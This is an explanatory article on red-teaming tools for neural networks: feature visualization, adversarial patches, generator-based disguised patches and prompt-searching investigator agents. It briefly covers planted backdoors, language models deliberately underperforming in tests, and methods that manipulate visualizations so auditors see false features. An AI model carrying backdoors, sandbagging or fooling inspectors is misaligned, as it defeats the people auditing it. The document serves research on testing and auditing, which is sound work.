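# Tools that search for inputs exposing failures in neural networks: how they work, what access they need and what they find

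## What these tools search for and how they can be compared

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on a collection of examples. Networks now classify photographs, steer vehicles and write text. They usually work well on inputs that resemble their training examples, but they can fail on other inputs in ways their developers did not expect. Researchers have built tools that automatically find inputs that cause these failures.

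Many of these tools descend from a 2009 proposal by Erhan, Bengio and others to keep a network's weights fixed and adjust the input until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares this to a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a series of images and recorded which ones made a single brain cell fire. Later researchers used the same idea to look for errors, first in image classifiers and then in language models. The network being tested is called the target model.

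The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which combines numbers from earlier neurons into one output number, its activation. A classifier ends in one neuron per class, and the raw score from each is called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A gradient lists how fast a chosen score rises or falls when each number in the input changes slightly. Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

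Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept. These features are one kind of latent, a general term for an internal variable of a network.

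### Test sets, attribution and synthesis

The usual way to evaluate a network is to run it on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training, and count the errors. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses of this method. A test set gives no evidence about how the network handles features that none of its examples contain. Learning a bias from the training data can also improve the network's score if the test set has the same bias. For example, a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, will learn to associate forks with food. If forks also appear next to food in the test photographs, this association raises the score.

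Test sets can also be too small to reveal rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in a million produces a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 random queries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of showing the problem, but a service with a billion queries a day would produce about a thousand such answers daily. Jones and colleagues estimate these rare events by extrapolating from the riskiest test queries, assuming that test queries and real queries come from the same source. If that source lacks the feature that causes a failure, a larger sample from it will not reveal the failure.

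Benchmarks for language models have a related limit. They cover only the failures their builders knew about at the time (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

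Attribution methods, also known as saliency methods, estimate how much each part of a given input contributed to the output. For a photograph, the result is usually a heat map over the pixels. This can help explain an error that someone has already found, but the tester needs an image that contains the responsible feature. Even with such an image, most of the attribution methods that Casper and colleagues tried on deliberately planted bugs struggled to outperform a simple edge detector.

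Synthesis methods build an image or text that makes the network fail in a way the tester specifies. Building the input helps separate causes from things that merely accompany them. As Nguyen and colleagues note, if a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show which one the neuron is responding to. An image built from scratch to excite the neuron should contain mostly what excites it. However, synthesised inputs are not real ones, so their relevance to deployment needs separate evidence. Optimisation also tends to return one extreme example, whereas browsing a dataset would show the whole range of inputs that have some effect. Some tools therefore search large pools of real images, or paste real images together in new combinations.

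### The common objective and the four parts of a tool

One formula covers nearly every tool of this kind. Choose the input x that maximises

F(x) + λR(x)

F is the search objective, a number that measures the extent to which the failure has occurred, such as the logit of a chosen wrong class. R expresses the prior, which restricts the search to certain inputs, such as smooth images or fluent text. The weight λ sets how much R counts relative to F.

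When the tester can compute gradients, the simplest way to climb is to repeat one small step:

x ← x + η · ∂/∂x [F(x) + λR(x)]

Here η is the step size. The procedure uses the same calculus as training, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. It is not guaranteed to find the best possible x, because the function being maximized has many local maxima.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early prior for images, R(x) = −‖x‖², which penalises pixel values far from zero. It yields mostly grey pictures with a few edges and colours in the places that matter for the class. For text, *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that scores each candidate prompt by how strongly it activates a chosen latent or favours a chosen output, and by how probable its tokens are according to a language model. The second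 score serves as R. Running the search at many values of λ produces prompts ranging from gibberish with a strong effect to fluent sentences with a weaker one.

With λ at zero, image searches tend to end in noise that activates the network but means nothing to a person. Strong priors give realistic pictures, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear which parts of a picture came from the network under study and which from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues also interpret the formula probabilistically, with F as the logarithm of the probability of the failure given x, and R as the logarithm of the probability of encountering x. With λ = 1, the sum is largest for the input that is most probable given that the failure occurred. Finding that input would be ideal for a tester, but it requires an accurate model of how likely each input is to occur. Simple priors are far from accurate.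 For example, a smoothness penalty rates a blank grey image above almost any photograph.

A prior can also be a strict limit. For example, a tool may consider only pictures that an image generator G can produce. It then searches over the generator's internal code z to maximise F(G(z)).

Each tool thus has an objective, a prior, a search method and a judge, which is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In an invented example, a recycling plant uses a camera and a classifier to separate waste paper from batteries, which can catch fire in the shredder. A tester wants to know whether a printed label on a battery could make the classifier output "paper".

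- Objective: the logit for paper minus the logit for battery, averaged over many photographs of batteries with the label pasted on.
- Prior: the label must be smooth and use colours that a printer can reproduce.
- Search method: gradient ascent on the pixels of the label.
- Judge: a worker who sticks the printed label on real batteries and checks that each is still plainly a battery and that the classifier calls it paper.

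Suppose a typical photograph has logits of 6 for battery and 2 for paper. With only these two classes, softmax gives paper a probability of 1.8 per cent. If the finished label changes the logits to 5 for battery and 7 for paper, the probability of paper rises to 88 per cent.

Changing one part of the tool can change what it finds or what access it needs. If the prior were an image generator, the label might come out looking like newsprint, giving the tester a cause they could name. If the search made random edits and kept only those that raised the score, instead of using gradient ascent, the tester would no longer need access to the network's internals. If the objective were the classifier's running time, the tool would search for inputs that delay the conveyor belt.

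The judge matters because a search can raise F without producing the failure the tester had in mind. In one test by Graham and colleagues, the tool had to edit a sentence so that a story about a politician's healthcare plan would continue with "rash" and not "sound". It inserted near-nonsense about fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely through its medical meaning. This raised the score but showed little about how the model evaluates a reckless plan. A similar problem affects classifiers. A search can often raise a class's probability most easily by lowering the logits of all the other classes, so many image tools maximise the class's own logit instead.

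Tools for language models have the same four parts, in different forms. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train one language model, the investigator, to write prompts for another, the target. The objective is the log-probability that the target produces a given text, or that its answer satisfies a written criterion. The prior is a term that rewards fluent prompts, and the trained investigator performs the search. For written criteria, another language model is the judge. Its score is also part of the objective, so a prompt that exploits the judge's mistakes would count as a success.

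The formula defines a search for a single input, so a tool that follows it may return many inputs that use the same trick. Li and colleagues add a term that rewards variety. Wei and colleagues maximise the total score of a set of prompts, while limiting the set's size and requiring a minimum level of diversity and a minimum share of threat categories in which at least one prompt succeeds.

### What the tester can see, and what the tester must already know

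The choice of search method depends largely on access to the target model.

| Access | What the tester obtains | What the search can use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box access) | Everything inside the model | The best direction for changing every input number at once |
| Activations | Internal numbers for each input tried | Scores based on chosen neurons or latents, with trial and error |
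| Output probabilities | Logits, or probabilities for classes or tokens | A graded score that shows whether a small change helped |
| Text or label only (query-only access) | The final answer | Success or failure, or a judge's score for the answer |
| Surrogate only | Full access to a different model | Any method on that model, then a check on the target |

Gradients can greatly reduce the number of queries a search needs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all of them. A tester who sees only output probabilities could change each number slightly and watch the score, but this would take 150,529 queries per step. Practical methods change many numbers together and need far fewer queries, though their estimates are rougher. If the tester sees only labels, most small changes leave the label the same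 and so don't show which direction to search. Gradients are less of an advantage for text, because tokens can't change by small amounts and a gradient can only suggest which replacements to try.

A surrogate is a model that the tester can fully inspect, used in place of a target that outsiders can't inspect. Searching on a surrogate relies on transfer, meaning that an input found on one model causes the same failure in another.

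Query-only access is commonly called "black-box", but "grey-box" has no settled meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it for partial access to internals, such as activations or sampling probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights. Two tests described as "grey-box" may therefore have relied on entirely different kinds of access.

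Researchers disagree about how much access a test needs. In a paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods find more failures, even in systems the public will only query, and that many query-only methods are slow approximations of gradient search. They concede that some query-only methods compete well on language models, and that these tend to find natural-sounding prompts where gradient methods find unintelligible strings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for query access as the minimum, because queries work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, since a tester can search with gradients and then confirm each finding through the product's ordinary interface.

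Outside evaluators seldom have that option. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the internals of leading models as highly limited. Developers have a security reason to limit access, because even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Evaluators are also short of time. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

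Tools also differ in the data they require. Attribution needs the failing input. The label search at the recycling plant needs ordinary photographs of batteries, but none that already fool the classifier. Image synthesis can work without the target's training set, although a generator used as the prior has been trained on its own data.

The tools also differ in whether the tester must name the failure in advance. Most need a wrong class, a forbidden sentence or a written criterion for F to measure. For a classifier, the tester can try every possibility, but 1,000 classes make 999,000 ordered pairs of true class and wrong answer. A language model's possible failures can't be listed this way. Naming a behaviour requires much less knowledge than identifying its cause, and several tools start from a suspected behaviour and search for the input that triggers it. A tool that visualises neurons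 needs no named failure, but a person has to notice that something in the pictures is wrong.

### The kinds of failure

A network is fragile to small perturbations when a change too slight to matter to a person alters its output. In a well-known case cited by Nguyen and colleagues, a network labeled a barely altered picture of a school bus as "ostrich". Usually the only way to describe such a change is to list the altered pixels.

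In a mistaken association between a feature and a class, the network treats something recognisable, such as a fork, as evidence for a class to which it does not belong. Errors on rare natural inputs occur with genuine, unmanipulated photographs or sentences, and the network fails because the object, the setting or their combination is unusual. A mistaken association may cause such an error, but a tool can find the failing photographs without identifying the association.

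A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph or a phrase in a prompt. The usual way to plant one is to tamper with a small part of the training data. Graham and colleagues built models that answer science questions correctly until a key phrase appears and then give wrong answers. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor whenever the test data lack the trigger.

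Unwanted behaviours of language models include helping with dangerous requests, inventing facts and deliberately underperforming in tests. They are harder to define than a wrong label, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on the context and on who judges it. Excessive computation is another kind of failure, in which an input makes the model run far longer or use far more energy than a normal input would, for example by causing an extremely long reply. Tests that measure only accuracy miss this failure, because the answer may still be correct.

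## Optimising an image directly: feature visualization and adversarial patches

Feature visualization means creating an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron or output. For an image classifier, the search starts from random noise and repeats the gradient step described earlier, shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 of these steps per image. An adversarial patch is made the same way, except that the program changes only a small region, which it pastes into ordinary photographs. Both methods need gradients and therefore white-box access.

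### Why the raw search produces noise

One likely reason a search without a prior ends in noise is that small changes scattered across an image can raise the score a long way before any recognisable object appears. Suppose, in a simplified case, that the score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph, each between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every number by 0.01, in whichever direction helps, raises the score by about 15, although a person would barely notice the difference.

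The network's architecture adds to the noise. Many classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image and shrink the result from layer to layer. According to *Feature Visualization*, the shrinking steps create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and each update adds them to the image. In 2017 nobody had a full explanation of the noise.

Some testers want this kind of input. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the search both to visualise neurons and to generate adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error. But a tester who wants to know which recognisable features a network responds to has to add a prior.

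### What each prior changes

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the search subtracts it from the score. In a black-and-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a checkerboard of single pixels has a total variation of 99,904, while one straight edge from top to bottom has 224. The penalty therefore suppresses noise much more than outlines, but it still weakens real edges and fine textures, as does blurring the picture after every step.

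Random transformations change the objective to an average:

maximise E_τ [F(τ(x))]

Here τ is a small change to the picture, chosen at random at each step. *Feature Visualization* shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5 per cent. Noise that depends on exact alignment with the network's filters tends to lose its effect when the picture moves, but a feature such as a dog's eye remains recognisable.

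Other priors change how the program stores the picture. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). A Fourier-space search adjusts these waves instead of the pixels:

x = 𝓕⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

The list z holds the wave coefficients, w multiplies the low-frequency coefficients by larger numbers, and 𝓕⁻¹ converts the result into pixels. A step of a given size therefore changes broad shapes more than fine texture. The search can still reach any picture, but *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that storing the image differently changes which local maximum the search is likely to reach.

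The Fourier method stopped working well as networks grew deeper. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of square tiles. The resulting pictures contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The paper's alternative, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over natural photographs and lets the search change only the phase, which determines where each wave's peaks fall. The researchers chose phase because people mainly rely on it to recognise objects.

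MACO's pictures look more natural, but the realism has drawbacks. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's transformations (random crops and added noise), the average logit rose from about 5 to about 12, but the pictures moved further from real photographs. They also warn that a picture may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature, which is often what a tester is looking for.

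A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The search changes the CPPN's weights instead of changing the pixels directly. Each weight affects the whole picture, so neighbouring pixels tend to have related colours, and broad patterns appear before details. Unlike the Fourier method, a CPPN restricts which pictures the search can produce. The results look like paintings made with coloured light, and a deeper CPPN gives finer detail, so part of what the tester sees comes from the CPPN rather than the network being tested.

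### Output neurons and internal neurons

An output neuron represents a known class, so the tester can check its picture for anything that doesn't belong. In the earlier recycling plant example, a conveyor belt in the picture for "paper" would suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

But raising a class's logit doesn't guarantee that the network will choose that class. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, tested such pictures on the classifiers that had guided the search. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, assigned only 21 per cent of the Fourier pictures and 29 per cent of the MACO pictures to the intended class. Irrelevant features in the pictures seem to have caused the errors.

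A network has thousands of internal neurons, and it is not known at the start what each one represents. To choose which to visualise, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, one at a time, while the network processed validation photographs. They then visualised the ten neurons that most raised the logit of the suspected class. Görgün and colleagues instead traced each class score back to the three channels that contributed most to it. A channel is one filter's responses across the whole image. For "pineapple", these channels responded to collections of fruit, probably because many training photographs show pineapples among other fruit. Visualising the inside of a network can thus show which associations contribute to a class score.

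Images optimised to activate a neuron can be easy to misread. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, an image with eyes and downward curves suggested that a neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the set as a whole suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Rewarding differences can also make unrelated objects appear in the images.

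### Adversarial patches

Feature visualization builds a whole picture around one score. A patch tests whether a small region can override everything else in a scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the method with this objective:

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operator A transforms the patch p by t (for example, a rotation and a change of size) and pastes it into the photograph x at location l. Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability the classifier gives to the chosen wrong class ŷ. E is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations. Maximising this average is the same as minimising the expected loss, −log Pr.

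At each step the program draws a batch of photographs, pastes in the patch with random settings, and averages the gradients. Averaging favours changes to the patch that help in almost every scene over changes that help only against a blue sky or only in the top left corner, and that may hurt elsewhere. The logarithm strengthens this effect because it penalises near-total failures heavily. Suppose one patch gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 in half the scenes and 0.0001 in the rest, while another gives it 0.5 in every scene. The first patch does better in its best scenes, but its average log-probability is −4.6, against −0.7 for the second, so the search favours the second.

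Brown and colleagues trained one patch jointly against five ImageNet classifiers, then printed it and placed it on a table beside a banana. VGG16, one of the five, classified the scene as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence without the patch and as "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence with it. To test transfer, they also trained a patch on four of the classifiers and tried it on the fifth, pasting it at random positions into 400 test images for each patch size.

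As a control, Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster, which worked far less well than the optimised patches. Without this control, the result might have shown only that a classifier recognises toasters. They suggest, but did not directly test, that a classifier trained to give one label per image learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and that a patch exploits this by being more conspicuous than any real object.

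The patch works "anywhere" only within the range of the random settings. Brown and colleagues advised readers to keep the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright. On a third-party phone app that they had not used in training, the patch worked only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. They had not optimised its colours for printing, which may explain part of this weakness.

### What people learn from the pictures

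A visualization helps a tester only if the tester can draw correct conclusions from it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured this in two laboratory experiments with 10 and 23 participants. Participants saw either Fourier visualizations for one channel of Inception V1, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, or the photographs that activated that channel most and least. They then picked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly.

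In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs (guessing would give 50 per cent). Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With a single reference image, the scores fell to about 65 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations gave only slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones.

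Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. They answered that people mostly want explanations of how networks handle natural inputs. That is a good answer for everyday behaviour, but a weaker one for a tester looking for a feature that no available photograph contains, because the tester then can't use photographs, the better-performing alternative.

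The experiments also used the most extreme test images, which made the task easy. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave 323 online workers a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to decide which copy still activated the channel strongly. This tests a common argument for synthetic images, that they isolate the cause of a response. Participants scored about 67 per cent with synthetic references, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or mixtures, and 60 per cent with no references.

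These results may be due to a fault in the Fourier method. In a similar covering task with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues found that MACO pictures helped people predict the responses of output neurons significantly better than Fourier pictures did. The Fourier pictures did not help significantly more than seeing no pictures. Whichever pictures they saw, participants found the vision transformer harder to understand than the two convolutional networks.

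Instead of maximising activation, VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, adjusts a picture until its activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images, such as photographs from the class. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the pictures came much closer to the true class with VITAL than with the Fourier method or MACO. ResNet-50 also assigned 99.9 per cent of the VITAL pictures to the right class. The drawback for testing is that VITAL needs reference data and pulls the picture towards features in those data, so it is likely to be better at explaining ordinary behaviour than at revealing a trigger missing from the data.

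Better pictures may not be enough if the features themselves are hard to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) tested whether people could predict where a feature responds in a new image and describe what it represents. They analysed 13,400 answers from 377 participants about six vision transformers. The four foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) had less interpretable features than conventionally trained classifiers of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark they examined, so there is no reason to expect stronger models to be easier to inspect this way.

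### Manipulated visualizations

Nobody had altered the networks in any of these studies to mislead an inspector. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that behave normally on photographs but produce false visualizations. Their first method works because a search starting from noise never produces images that look like photographs. They added a small classifier to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 per cent accuracy. A modified "feather" neuron still responds to feathers in photographs, but for synthetic images it passes on the response of a different neuron, so the search produces a picture of a doughnut. Altering every output neuron in this way reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

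Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no classifier. Visualizations activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do, so they added filters to ResNet-50 that stay at zero until activation exceeds the range photographs produce. The visualizations for all 512 channels in one layer then looked nearly identical, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, point out that an inspector could spot such additions in the architecture. Their attack changes only the weights. It relies on knowing roughly where the search begins, and reshapes the neuron's response along the path from there to a picture of the attacker's choice. Along that path the gradient becomes

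γ(qᵗ − q)

where q is the current picture, qᵗ is the false one and γ is a constant. Every step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, for example, only about 0.5 per cent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second term in the training keeps the network's activations on real photographs close to their old values. On ResNet-50, Bareeva and colleagues made the "wolf spider" neuron produce features of a Dalmatian, at the cost of one percentage point of accuracy (76.1 to 75.1 per cent).

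They also staged an audit, training a weapon detector on top of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and deliberately teaching it to label assault rifles as harmless. An auditor could normally discover this fault by tracing the "harmless" label back to the internal feature for assault rifles and visualizing that feature, which would show a rifle. After the manipulation, the visualization showed a penguin. The detector still labelled every assault rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3 to 98.0 per cent.

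The proposed defence is to look at the photographs that activate the feature most. In the weapon detector, the top 100 photographs before and after the attack overlapped heavily, and none of them showed a penguin. This defence works only if the auditor has photographs of the relevant object, so it gives up the main advantage of synthesis. Geirhos and colleagues add that other researchers have manipulated the top photographs too, and conclude that an auditor who did not train the model can't rely on feature visualization.

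Their other experiment compared how an unmodified Inception V1 processes photographs and visualizations of the same class, layer by layer. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Visualizations scored near 0 against photographs of their own class for roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues infer that visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images, and recommend them for exploration but not for confirmation. This matters less to a tester than to a scientist, since an input that produces a wrong answer is still a failure even if the network processes it unusually. But a suspicion drawn from a visualization needs a check on real photographs.

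### The failures an extreme image can expose

Feature visualization finds a peak of a neuron's response, but many different functions share the same peak. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, someone who guesses 0.5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, even knowing exactly which inputs produce the highest and lowest activation can't guarantee a smaller worst-case error. The proof concerns guarantees, so it is compatible with the 82 per cent accuracy that Borowski's participants achieved.

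The image that produces the strongest response can also be far outside normal experience. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity from images. The optimised pictures became coarser and more complex from early to later visual areas, as neuroscientists would expect. Yet the picture for the brain's face area produced a predicted response about four times as strong as the response to a photograph of a face.

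Optimising an image to maximise a score favours features that the network has learned strongly, so it is likely to miss those that shift the score only slightly or only in one kind of scene. The methods also favour localised features. Görgün and colleagues report that every method they compared, including their own, had difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. A patch covers only one region, so it can't reproduce a change to the whole picture, such as fog.

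Within those limits, a tester with white-box access needs little data, or none for Fourier and CPPN visualizations. The resulting images may still be hard to describe. When Casper and colleagues compared tools on planted bugs, patches made with an image generator did best overall.

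## Searching through an image generator for features people can describe

A tester can use a patch optimised pixel by pixel to prove that a classifier is vulnerable, but may learn little about why. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) includes one that caused a classifier to label bees as flies. The patch consisted of fine patterns with no coherent objects, so a tester can see that this arrangement of pixels works, but not whether a real object near a bee could cause the same error.

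Animals often fool one another with features that are easy to describe. The ringlet butterfly has spots on its wings that look like eyes and startle different predators, from different angles and against different backgrounds. Casper and colleagues looked for features like these that fool a classifier, and called them feature-level adversaries.

### From pixels to latents

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The 2021 paper used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from photographs. The generator computes several layers of internal activations, called latents, between its input and the finished picture. The search keeps the generator's weights fixed and adds a perturbation, δ, to the latents. The remaining layers then turn the perturbed latents into a picture.

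The generator's layers have learned to produce objects, textures and shading, so changing the latents usually gives the image a new colour, part or surface. Scattered pixel noise is much harder to produce this way. The program calculates gradients backwards through the classifier and then the generator, so the tester needs white-box access to both.

Earlier researchers had also searched generator latents, but mostly to fool small classifiers trained on simple datasets. Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and tried three ways of inserting the feature. The first pastes a generated square, covering a sixteenth of the image, into a photograph. The second alters a block of latents to change one region of a generated picture. The third cuts out such a region and uses it as an irregularly shaped patch. The square patches generally worked best.

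### The loss, term by term

The search looks for the δ that minimises

E_{x,t,l} [L_CE(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + L_reg(A(x, δ, t, l))]

C is the target classifier and y is the wrong class chosen by the tester. A works as in the pixel-level method, except it first generates the patch from the perturbed latents. E is again the average over photographs x, transformations t and positions l. The transformations include blur, noise, rotation and changes of colour and perspective. L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability C assigns to y.

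The regulariser, L_reg, is the prior:

L_reg(a) = λ₁TV(a) + λ₂L_D(P(a)) + λ₃H(C′(P(a))) − λ₄L_CE(C′(P(a)), y)

Here a is the altered image, P cuts out the patch and resizes it, and each λ sets the weight of one term.

- TV is total variation, the smoothness penalty that feature visualization also uses.
- L_D is low when the discriminator takes the patch for a real photograph.
- H is the entropy of a second classifier, C′, when it sees the patch alone. Entropy is 0 if C′ puts all its probability on one class and 6.9 if it spreads it evenly over 1,000 classes. Lowering it makes the patch look like one definite thing.
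- The last term penalises resemblance to the wrong class. If C′ gives the patch a 50 per cent chance of being a fly, the cross-entropy is 0.7. If it gives 0.1 per cent, the cross-entropy is 6.9, and the minus sign makes this the better patch.

Without the last term, a search for a patch that turns bees into flies could produce a picture of a fly, which would reveal nothing. Casper and colleagues call the last three terms "disguise" regularisers, although the terms are meant to help a person learn what else can cause the error. The optimisation selects whatever disguise class best satisfies the terms together, so the tester doesn't choose it. For C′, the researchers used classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples because these led to patches that were easier to interpret.

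### From coloured circles to a traffic light

Casper and colleagues repeated the bee-to-fly search through the generator, without the disguise terms, and the resulting patch showed coloured circles. The circles suggest a traffic light, so adding a traffic light to a photograph of a bee should make the classifier label it a fly. To test this, they pasted a picture of a real traffic light into a bee photograph that the classifier had labelled "bee" with 55 per cent confidence. The classifier then labelled it "fly" with 97 per cent confidence.

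This is a copy/paste test, in which researchers paste one natural image into another to check whether a suspected feature causes the error. The test is useful because a synthesised patch may fool the classifier for a reason that nobody can see. The error might have come from a faint pattern among the coloured circles rather than from the circles themselves. Nobody had optimised the traffic light photograph against this classifier, so it is unlikely to contain the same pattern. If the patch had depended on that pattern, the traffic light would probably not have caused the error.

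The traffic light also covers part of the bee, so another object of the same size might have had some effect. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed decals on model vehicles, recommends size-matched controls for this reason. For most of their copy/paste attacks, the researchers also allowed themselves up to ten natural patches, and they illustrated each attack with the six photographs, out of 50, in which the wrong class gained most. The examples show that such errors exist, but not how often a traffic light would make the network mistake a bee for a fly.

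Another finding in the paper suggests that the starting photograph matters. Pasting a blue object into photographs of Indian elephants could make the classifier answer "African elephant". Yet when the researchers visualized the output neuron for African elephants, they saw no extra blue, and the pictures for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light. Feature visualization searches for what is typical of a class, while the patch search looks for whatever changes the classifier's answer from "bee" to "fly", and two similar classes may share most of their typical features.

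### How well the patches work, on screen and on paper

To measure the generator's contribution, Casper and colleagues compared seven methods: the full loss, five versions that left out the generator or some of the disguise terms, and the pixel-level patch. For each method, they made patches for random wrong classes until they had 250 disguised ones. A patch counted as disguised if the target classifier, shown the patch alone, did not assign it to the wrong class. For each patch, they then averaged the probability of the wrong class over 100 photographs.

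The pixel-level patches were the least effective at fooling the classifier, and only two methods produced disguised patches less often. All seven methods started from a generated picture and penalised total variation, so those two choices can't explain the difference. As a baseline, the researchers pasted in shrunken photographs of the wrong class. The classifier then gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024, so a small picture of the class is not enough to fool it.

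The disguises were imperfect. One patch, designed to make the classifier answer "pufferfish", clearly showed a crane, but its colours and markings were somewhat like a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suggest that these may stand out more once the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph, so a tester who looks only at the large patch could name the wrong feature. The researchers estimated how realistic the patches looked by using another classifier's confidence instead of human judgement. By that measure, the version without the discriminator was among the best, so the discriminator may add little.

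They also tested whether the patches still work when printed. They made 100 new disguised patches, printed the ten that worked best on screen, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier recognised every object without a patch. Over the 90 photographs with a patch, it gave the wrong class an average probability of 0.312, more than half of what the same patches had achieved on screen. The standard deviation was 0.318, so results varied widely between photographs. A typical patch would probably do worse, because these ten were chosen for their results on screen.

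The patches worked less well on a network they had not been trained against. The researchers trained patches on seven surrogate models and tested them on a held-out ResNet-50. Many failed, though a sizeable fraction gave the wrong class an average probability above 0.1. The patches were more useful for repairs. Across five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, training on altered images raised the network's accuracy at telling the two apart under the same kind of attack by an average of 42 percentage points. The gain may not extend to other kinds of attack.

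### Sampling many patches and retrieving natural ones

The original method produces one patch per search. In their work on planted bugs, Casper and colleagues finetuned the generator's weights instead of changing its latents, until its patches tended to fool the target. The tester can then sample as many patches as needed and keep the best. These patches also look different from those of the original method, so the two methods can suggest different features. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a modified version later set a record in a competition on planted bugs.

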